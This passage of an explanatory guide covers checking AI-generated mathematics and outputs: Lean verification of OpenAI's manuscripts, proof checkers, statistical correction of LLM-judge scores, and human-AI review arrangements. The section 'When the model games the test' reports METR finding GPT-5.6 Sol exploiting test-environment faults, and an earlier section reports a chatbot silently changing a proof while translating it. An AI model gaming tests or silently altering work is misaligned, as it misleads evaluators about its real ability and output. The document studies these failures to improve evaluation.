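|---|---|---|
| The 55% of manuscripts without Lean code | Nothing | The whole argument |
| About 38 theorems with code for a different result | That result | The main theorem |
| About 250 other theorems with code | A formal version of the main theorem | Whether it matches the theorem in the paper |

One manuscript in the middle group presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved the conjecture. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes the code as formalisations of many of the proofs and promises more.

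Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, the Xena post reported that nobody had yet checked this systematically for the whole release, though its author had no reason to expect failures. Rerunning a machine check can also be difficult. To rerun the check of Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before commenting on it, the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

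OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean kept such errors out of the other papers. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, which had a 55% chance of occurring in a paper without code even if Lean made no difference.

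OpenAI's internal review also missed errors. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that an AI checker found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified when released. They had no human authors, so nobody could have explained them on video as STOC now requires.

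The remaining reading was left to any mathematicians who took an interest. If we assume a careful review takes 20 hours, the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. The model used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

### When the written argument is different

Even if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the argument in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

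Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker than the lemma as written. They do not claim that the lemma is false, and Lean still confirms the formal version of the final theorem. The mismatch matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, because Lean has not checked the paper's version.

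Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. This limit applies to the worst cases, so an AI could still translate most papers well. Someone would have to compare the translation with the original to check whether it had.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Five physicists and mathematicians spent part of November 2026 checking a proof that Lean had already accepted. OpenAI had asked the committee, chaired by David Gross, to examine its proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Early in the month, the members were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed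 with the written argument (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They planned to release the Lean proof before the 1,147 written pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded that the difficult question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

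They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. A kernel can't detect this, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who had the main idea.

The committee drew criticism for keeping the material private while it worked. It still thought a short, fixed delay was valuable but decided that the group doing the checking should not set that rule alone. On 25 November it released everything else it had received, labelled as unassessed and with a list of known problems. This let other researchers start checking too, but anyone who skipped the label might assume the committee had approved the material.

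### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing right ones

For proofs without Lean code, a language model can look for mistakes in the written argument. Liu sets such a checker the goal of rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a small share, τ, of the right ones:

maximise Pr(reject | wrong proof), subject to Pr(reject | right proof) ≤ τ

The checker should reject as many wrong proofs as it can (specificity) while accepting at least a fraction 1 − τ of right ones (sensitivity). Without this limit, it could catch every wrong proof by rejecting everything. Liu calls this one-sided verification because the limit applies only to the rejection of right proofs.

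OSVerify, the checker that found the mistakes in OpenAI's preprints, takes the same approach as the screen in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One AI agent proposes errors, and another judges whether each is real and how serious it is. This uses the fact that language models are often better at confirming an error than at finding it.

The table gives the share of wrong proofs each method rejected with τ set at 5%. The developers used a weak language model to simulate problems that are too hard for a strong one.

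| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify benchmark | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| A vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A result of 0% means the method could not reject any wrong proofs without also rejecting too many right ones. On research problems, even the best version accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs.

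Suppose 200 of 1,000 manuscripts are wrong. At its rate for research problems, the untrained OSVerify would reject 116 of the wrong ones and pass 84. It would also reject up to 40 of the 800 correct ones. About 10% of the manuscripts that passed would still be wrong, down from 20%. A reader would have less to do but could not yet skip reading the manuscripts that passed.

The 5% cap on wrong rejections is also uncertain because the research set contained only 35 correct proofs. A checker that rejected one of them would meet the cap, but could plausibly reject as many as 13% of correct proofs in the long run.

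Liu's examples from real research are promising. OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of a conjecture about elliptic curves, and suggested repairs, after 12 rounds of checking by other AI systems had found nothing. But OSVerify comes from Liu's own group, and the examples are selected successes, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms mathematicians would face in everyday use.

### When the model games the test

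A test can also mislead when a model finds a way to pass it without doing the task. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow.

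| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model and use the same runs. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other four runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the way cheating is counted can change it greatly.

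None of the rules is fully fair. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success rewards the wrong ability. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The two lower estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. An organisation that looked only at the final scores would have seen something close to the highest estimate. It could avoid this by reading a sample of the runs that passed and deciding beforehand how to count any cheating. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a change in wording could change the same model's score.

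### Passing tests and being usable

Code can legitimately pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. In an August 2025 research update, METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The code lacked tests or documentation or was of poor quality. METR estimated that making it ready would take a developer 20 to 30 minutes on average.

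METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which open-source maintainers reviewed code written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected code written by people. However, the agents could not revise their code in response to comments, as a human developer would, and newer models may do better.

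The organisation could measure the same gap in its letters. Suppose its reviewers read 100 randomly chosen drafts that passed every automatic test and find 15 unfit to send. The tests are missing problems in about 15% of the letters they pass, give or take 7 percentage points. If most of those 15 letters have the same fault, such as the wrong appeals office, the organisation can add a test that checks every later letter for it.

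## Using a model as judge and correcting it with human labels

A program can confirm that a letter gives the right appeal deadline, but it can't test whether the letter would make sense to the person who asked. A judge model, which is an AI model that grades another model's output, can attempt that for all 10,000 answers. It also makes mistakes, so the share of answers it passes is not the share that are right. The organisation can correct the figure with a random sample of human labels, in six steps:

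1. Write a rubric that lists what an answer must contain and what makes it fail. Try it on old answers and revise it.
2. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings, then run it on all 10,000 answers.
3. Pick 500 of these answers at random and have reviewers label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. This is the calibration set.
4. Compare the two sets of verdicts to estimate the judge's errors.
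5. Correct the judge's score for those errors.
6. Report the corrected score with its margin of error.

The calibration set must exclude the old answers from the first step. A team that rewrites the prompt after seeing a disagreement usually removes that disagreement, so the judge looks more accurate on those answers than on others. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares reusing them to p-hacking, adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so errors that reviewers miss remain in the result.

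### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the judge passes 90% of all answers. In the calibration set, it passes 97% of the answers that reviewers found correct (its sensitivity, q1) and fails 60% of those they found wrong (its specificity, q0). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these figures to estimate θ, the true share of correct answers. The share that the judge passes, p, consists of correct answers that it rightly passes and wrong ones that it misses:

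p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In this case θ is 0.50/0.57, or 87.7%, so 12.3% of the answers are wrong, not 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Multiplying a change in the true share of correct answers by J gives the change in the judge's pass rate. If a new model version got three percentage points fewer answers right, this judge's pass rate would fall by only 0.57 × 3, or 1.7 points. The pass rate is higher than the true share of correct answers when that share is below 93%, and lower when it is above 93%, because wrong rejections then outnumber wrong passes.

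The margin of error has to allow for uncertainty in p, q0 and q1. Apart from small adjustments that Lee and colleagues add for small samples, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the 9,500 answers that only the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set, here about 61 and 439. The 95% margin is ±3.8 points. Much of it comes from estimating specificity with only 61 wrong answers. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%, which by itself moves the corrected score between 84.4% and 89.9%.

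The organisation would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the human labels, which give a margin of ±2.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It leaves out the direct evidence about θ, which is that 439 of 500 randomly chosen answers were right.

A more accurate judge can reverse this. When 87.7% of answers are correct, the correction beats using the same number of human labels alone if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both above about 92%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

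### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

θ = judge's pass rate on the other 9,500 − (judge's pass rate on the 500 − reviewers' pass rate on the 500)

Among the 500 labelled answers, the judge wrongly passes about 25 and wrongly rejects about 13, which makes its pass rate 2.3 points too high. The corrected score is 90.0 − 2.3, again 87.7%.

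The judge helps here because its error varies less from answer to answer than the answers' quality does. If we count a wrong pass as +1, a wrong rejection as −1 and an agreement as 0, the error has a variance of 0.075. The human verdicts, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, have a variance of 0.108. The margin is therefore

±1.96 × √(0.09/9,500 + 0.075/500) = ±2.5 points

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels are a random sample. They also describe a tuned version, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

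θ = reviewers' pass rate on the 500 + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 9,500 − judge's pass rate on the 500)

Suppose reviewers pass 86% of the sample, and the judge passes 88% of it but 90% of the other answers. The sample probably contains more bad answers than the rest, so the estimate should be above 86%. The best λ here is about 0.65, which adds 0.65 of the judge's 2-point gap and gives 87.3%. If the judge were useless, λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 86%.

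| Method, with 500 human labels | Margin | Human labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.8 points | About 290 |
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 points | 500 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | ±2.5 points | About 680 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | ±2.3 points | About 790 |

The basic prediction-powered estimate saves about a quarter of the labels, or 180 out of 680, which would have cost $1,800 at $10 per check. The judge saves money only if its verdicts cost less than that. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, paid about 0.2 cents per verdict for short gradings, or roughly $20 for 10,000. A judge that had to search the web, like Huang and colleagues' fact-checker, would cost about $1,800 for 10,000 articles at 18 cents each, which would cancel the saving.

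The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labels are old. Suppose the organisation keeps last month's calibration set while the share of correct answers falls from 87.7% to 80%, and the judge's pass rate falls to 85.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 80% because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The basic prediction-powered estimate subtracts last month's 2.3 points and gives 83.3%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

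The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't require a representative calibration set, so a team can add wrong answers from earlier checks. With 144 wrong and 356 right answers, close to the split that Lee and colleagues recommend, the margin shrinks from ±3.8 to ±3.4 points.

### Letting the judge choose what people read

The judge can also help reviewers catch errors. It rejects about 1,000 answers, of which about 740 are wrong. The other 490 or so errors are among the 9,000 answers it passes.

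If reviewers check 250 of the rejected answers and 250 of the passed ones, they will find about 198 errors, compared with about 61 in a simple random sample of 500. They can still get an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate if they choose answers at random within each group and weight each group's error rate by the group's size, as with the high-stakes answers earlier. The margin is ±2.6 points, slightly narrower than the ±2.9 from the simple random sample.

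### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. If the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at its task, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective number of human labels. With such a judge, 500 human labels give an estimate at most as precise as 1,000 would give alone, even if the judge grades a billion answers.

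The theorem assumes that each answer and each verdict is either right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the correction doesn't use knowledge of which questions are hard. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that the tuned prediction-powered estimate is the most precise unbiased estimate under these conditions. With unlimited judge verdicts, it multiplies the value of each label by

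1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that ρ² is at most one half.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge makes at least 100 grading mistakes. If the judge catches 70 of the wrong answers, it misses 30, so it must also reject at least 70 correct ones. However many wrong answers it catches, it rejects at least as many correct ones, so at least half of the answers it rejects are correct.

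To turn this into a limit on ρ², let a be the share of rejected answers that are wrong and w the share of all answers that are wrong. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and r the share of all answers that it rejects. Then

ρ² = (a − w)/(1 − w) × (c − r)/(1 − r)

Since a is at most one half, the first fraction is at most one half too, and the second can't exceed 1. (This covers any judge whose rejections are more accurate than chance. A judge that does worse than chance but still agrees with the truth at least half the time has an even lower ρ².)

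The theorem doesn't apply to the judge in the running case, because the judge agrees with reviewers on 92.5% of answers, while the model gets only 87.7% right. But the judge's ρ² is only 0.70 × 0.56, or 0.39, so using it is equivalent to having at most 1.6 times as many human labels. Raising its specificity from 60% to 80% would increase that limit to 2.4 times.

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the prediction-powered estimate rises from two to four. A judge can be this accurate if it is a stronger model, or if grading is easier than answering. For example, a judge given the correct deadline only has to compare two dates, while the model that drafted the letter had to find the right rule. The newest and strongest models may have no stronger judge, so an easier grading task is the more promising way to raise the limit.

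In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain was usually well below two. With pass/fail verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain was larger when the judge gave a probability instead, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate than the judge. Current models are far better, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it still applies when both improve together.

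A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them backwards if nobody corrects its scores. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a model right whenever their answers agree. The judge is right on 84% of the questions, and the models are right on all of those and some others. A model that is right on 90% agrees with the judge on the 84% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong, so it scores 94%. A model that is right on 95% scores 89%, and a perfect model scores 84%.

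### How many labels are enough

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or group in a comparison, and advises against computing any statistics with fewer than 15. These minimums come from simulations of whether the intervals are reliable, and meeting them doesn't make the results precise. In the running case, 30 labels would include only about four wrong answers and give a margin of about ±9 points, even with the tuned estimate.

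How much the judge adds can be worked out from ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels/all answers))

With 500 labels, 10,000 answers and a ρ² of 0.39, this gives the 790 in the table above. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, the point at which the labels are worth about one and a half times their number. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to be worth using. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.62, so it only just meets the higher threshold.

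The correction is needed even when kappa is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, which most researchers would consider excellent. Tests on its raw scores still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For scores on a scale, the risk of such false positives was often highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge makes little random error, so even a small, consistent bias can look like a real difference.

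A worked example by Arawjo shows how a judge's bias can mislead a developer. A student adds rules for plainer writing to an AI that gives feedback on practice job interviews, and a judge model scores the feedback from 60 sessions, with 25 as the top score. The scores show no benefit, with plain writing 0.08 points behind. But the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules make feedback shorter. The student labels 15 sessions under each version, and correcting the judge's scores with these labels puts plain writing 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The data are simulated with a true gain of 1.5 points, so the correction came close, and it didn't require the student to suspect that length was the problem.

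Perfect agreement on a small sample can also be misleading. If the judge and reviewers agree on all 30 labels, the prediction-powered estimate is calculated as if the judge made no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labelled set, one wrong pass and one wrong rejection, and reporting that they were added.

### Bias towards a judge's own style

Dorner and colleagues cite research in which models rated their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs. Other studies they cite found that judges prefer longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. Self-preference is hard to detect from the scores alone, because a model's own answers may be better. Human labels make it possible to distinguish bias from better answers. The bias is the judge's average error on its own model family's answers minus its average error on the other model's answers.

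Suppose models A and B each get 87.7% of answers right, and the judge belongs to A's family. The judge passes 55% of A's wrong answers but only 40% of B's, perhaps because it has more trouble detecting errors in a familiar style. Under this judge, A scores 91.8% and B scores 90.0%.

If the team labels only B's answers and uses those labels to correct both scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula, the false gap grows from 1.8 points to 3.2. B's score is now right, but A's is still about 91%. The formula divides by Youden's J, which enlarges any difference in how the judge treats the two models.

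Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| How Gemma 3's lead was estimated | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
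| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With one shared calibration set, the corrected result was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its 95% interval excluded zero. With separate calibration sets, the Rogan–Gladen estimates had intervals too wide to be useful. The tuned estimate got the direction right but badly overstated the lead.

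The judges were very poor at grading Gemma 3's answers. Youden's J on these answers was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. The Gemma judge also underrated the Gemma model, so belonging to the same model family does not reliably predict the direction of a judge's bias.

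A shared calibration set can be unsafe even after passing this test. On mathematics questions, J was moderate for both models and the differences could have been due to chance. Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 5.7 to 8.9 points behind. The tuned estimates with separate sets were within about 1.2 points of the truth.

The organisation should therefore label answers from each model it compares. Even 500 labels per model would measure the difference in the judge's bias between models only to within about 3.6 points, which is too imprecise to detect the 1.8-point bias in the example. A judge from a third provider is a sensible precaution, since it at least avoids the judge directly favouring its own output.

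### How many people a panel of judges is worth

Adding more judges can cancel out one judge's biases only if their mistakes differ. The design effect for clustered errors applies here too. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.25, 32 judges are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can be equivalent to more than four.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested LLM judges on three language tasks in which 100 people had labelled each item. In two of the tasks, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. Because people often disagree about such items, the paper measured how closely the judges' split of votes matched the split among the 100 people.

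On the language tasks, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people chosen at random. On a separate test of judging whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 matched only 1.5 people. Adding 32 similar judges would raise the figures for the language tasks by about 0.1 at most.

The same 32 judges were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people when Li and colleagues measured how varied the judges' errors were instead of how well the panel matched people. A panel can have varied errors and still be far from the human verdicts, so a team that wants to replace human labels should look at the lower figures, which measure agreement with people.

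Replacing judges on the panel helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the variety of errors by 25% to 56%. The removed judges were among the top six in individual accuracy, and the added ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. The top judges had been making many of the same mistakes. A team can find such replacements only if it already has human labels for its own task.

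### Clearer rubrics

When judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear. Han and Kim tested a way to fix it without human labels. Five model judges from three providers applied each clause of a rubric to sample items, and an editing model rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most.

On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance among any number of judges, rose by 0.069, from 0.58 to about 0.65. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' correlation with expert ratings didn't detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

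The repair also produced no clear gain on medical conversations or chatbot dialogue. On the medical conversations, agreement with physicians fell slightly, but the fall could be due to chance after Han and Kim corrected for the number of comparisons.

Disagreement among judges may still be an easy way to find unclear clauses, as long as a person decides what each clause should mean. If judges disagree about whether every letter must mention appeals, an editing model can make the judges agree by picking either answer, but only the organisation knows which one it wants.

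The choice of judges also affects how much their agreement means. In all three datasets, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different providers did. The groups also differed in model size, so provider may not be the only cause. Still, a panel of models from one company could make a rubric look clearer than it is.

### When a judge goes out of date

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the cases it grades change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift" and mentions changes in user behaviour and in an application's policies as possible causes. A new benefit rule could cause this drift in the organisation's judge, and so could a new drafting model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

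Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used answers from older, weaker models to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. When the judges graded answers from newer, stronger models, their accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, usually with little loss of accuracy on the older ones.

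Almost all the judges also did worse on questions that had not been in their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. The judges were all fairly small models with special training, so the accuracy of a leading model with only a rubric in its prompt may change differently over time.

The provider can also change the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at intervals. The answers and labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the scores must come from the judge. The organisation could regrade its 500 labelled answers every week without using any reviewer time. It should start with a null test, since the judge's verdicts also vary by chance.

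This check can't detect the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, because it uses old answers, and measuring how well the judge handles new ones requires fresh labels.

| What changed | Regrading old labelled answers | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updated the judge | The judge's verdicts change | Show how accurate the updated judge is |
| New answers are harder to grade | No change | The judge disagrees with people more often |
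| New answers contain more errors | No change | Reviewers fail more answers |

Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 40% while the share of correct answers stays at 87.7%. The judge now passes 92.5% of answers. If the organisation still uses its old calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts the share of correct answers at 92.0%, and the organisation will believe its answers have improved. If it labels 500 new answers every week, the tuned estimate stays unbiased and its margin widens only from ±2.3 to ±2.6 points.

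## Delegating part of the check to AI while a person decides

Human labels can correct a judge model's average score, but they don't show whether a particular letter is safe to send, so somebody still has to check that letter. In delegated checking, an AI does some of the searching, arguing or sorting, while a person stays responsible for the verdict. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person does | What has to be true |
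|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Points out possible faults | Confirms or dismisses each one | Faults are easier to confirm than to find |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers | Decides which is right | The truth is easier to defend than a falsehood |
| Decomposition | Splits the task into parts | Checks the parts that need a person | Correct parts add up to a correct whole |
| Escalation | Settles clear cases and passes on doubtful ones | Decides the doubtful ones | The AI is less confident when it is wrong, and people do better on those cases |

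### How many errors two checkers miss

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, an AI catches 70%, and the reviewer confirms every real error the AI flags. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of errors. If 50 of the 500 answers checked in a week are wrong, they would miss three, compared with ten for the reviewer alone.

A human reviewer and an AI checker are unlikely to miss errors independently of each other, as is also the case with two human reviewers. The person may also check less carefully after seeing that the AI found nothing.

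| How the reviewer and the AI work together | Errors missed | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 6% | 3 |
| The reviewer relaxes and catches 40% of the errors that the AI misses | 18% | 9 |
| The AI misses every error that the reviewer would miss | 20% | 10 |
| The reviewer always accepts the AI's verdict | 30% | 15 |
| The reviewer finds nothing alone and also dismisses a tenth of the AI's real finds | 37% | 18 or 19 |

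If the blind spots of the AI and the reviewer overlap completely, the AI adds nothing but does no harm. The pair does worse than the reviewer alone only if the reviewer's behaviour changes. If the AI misses 30% of errors and the reviewer alone misses 20%, the pair breaks even when 0.3 × (1 − c) = 0.2, where c is the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer still catches. This gives c = 1/3, so a reviewer who catches less than a third of what the AI misses would do better without it.

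### Pointing out possible faults

An AI checking a benefits letter could mark a sentence that looks wrong and quote the handbook rule it seems to break. The reviewer would open the rule, decide whether the sentence breaks it, and judge the whole letter. This saves time if the warning is specific. If the AI warns only that the letter "may contain outdated information", the reviewer still has to search for the error.

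False alarms also waste time. If the AI flags 35 of the 50 wrong answers and 45 of the 450 right ones, more than half of its warnings are false.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers, and in 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

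Some evidence suggests that criticising answers is easier than producing them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) had eight models answer questions and criticise answers. Depending on the model, between 16% and 99% of the answers were right, but 88% to 96% of the critiques were sound. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had the lowest score for answers, but 95% of its critiques were sound. However, a stronger model judged the answers and critiques, so the test would not reveal mistakes that the judging model shared with the others.

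The best evidence that critique helps people comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studied rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit over a debt. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case. In an audit of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

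Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks case files, which average about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements. A model extracts quotes relevant to each requirement, a program confirms that the quotes appear in the file, and the model then recommends a verdict with the quotes attached. In a randomised test, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and were 26% faster. The assistant helped most when the evidence was scattered through the file. Accuracy on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the claim is too old, rose from 78% to 88%. When students only had to compare two amounts in known places, accuracy rose from 90% to 91%.

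Students using the assistant were about as accurate as the assistant alone, ranging from two points lower to three points higher depending on the requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working without it avoided. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers the assistant, but is weaker evidence that reviewers improve on its accuracy.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. A display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

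*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* found a similar result on a much larger scale. It examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects as they moved from human reviewers to language models and then to AI agents. In two of the three adoption patterns, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents reached decisions faster, but review quality did not consistently improve. The study is observational, so part of the difference in speed could come from which changes the agents reviewed. A company that relies heavily on AI review, like the one He and colleagues studied, can't take faster decisions as a sign of better review.

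### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge answers from systems that know more than the judge. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds, and then a person picks the winner. A debater can win by pointing out the flaw in its opponent's false argument, so the person doesn't have to find the flaw but does have to recognise it once the debater explains it.

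Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

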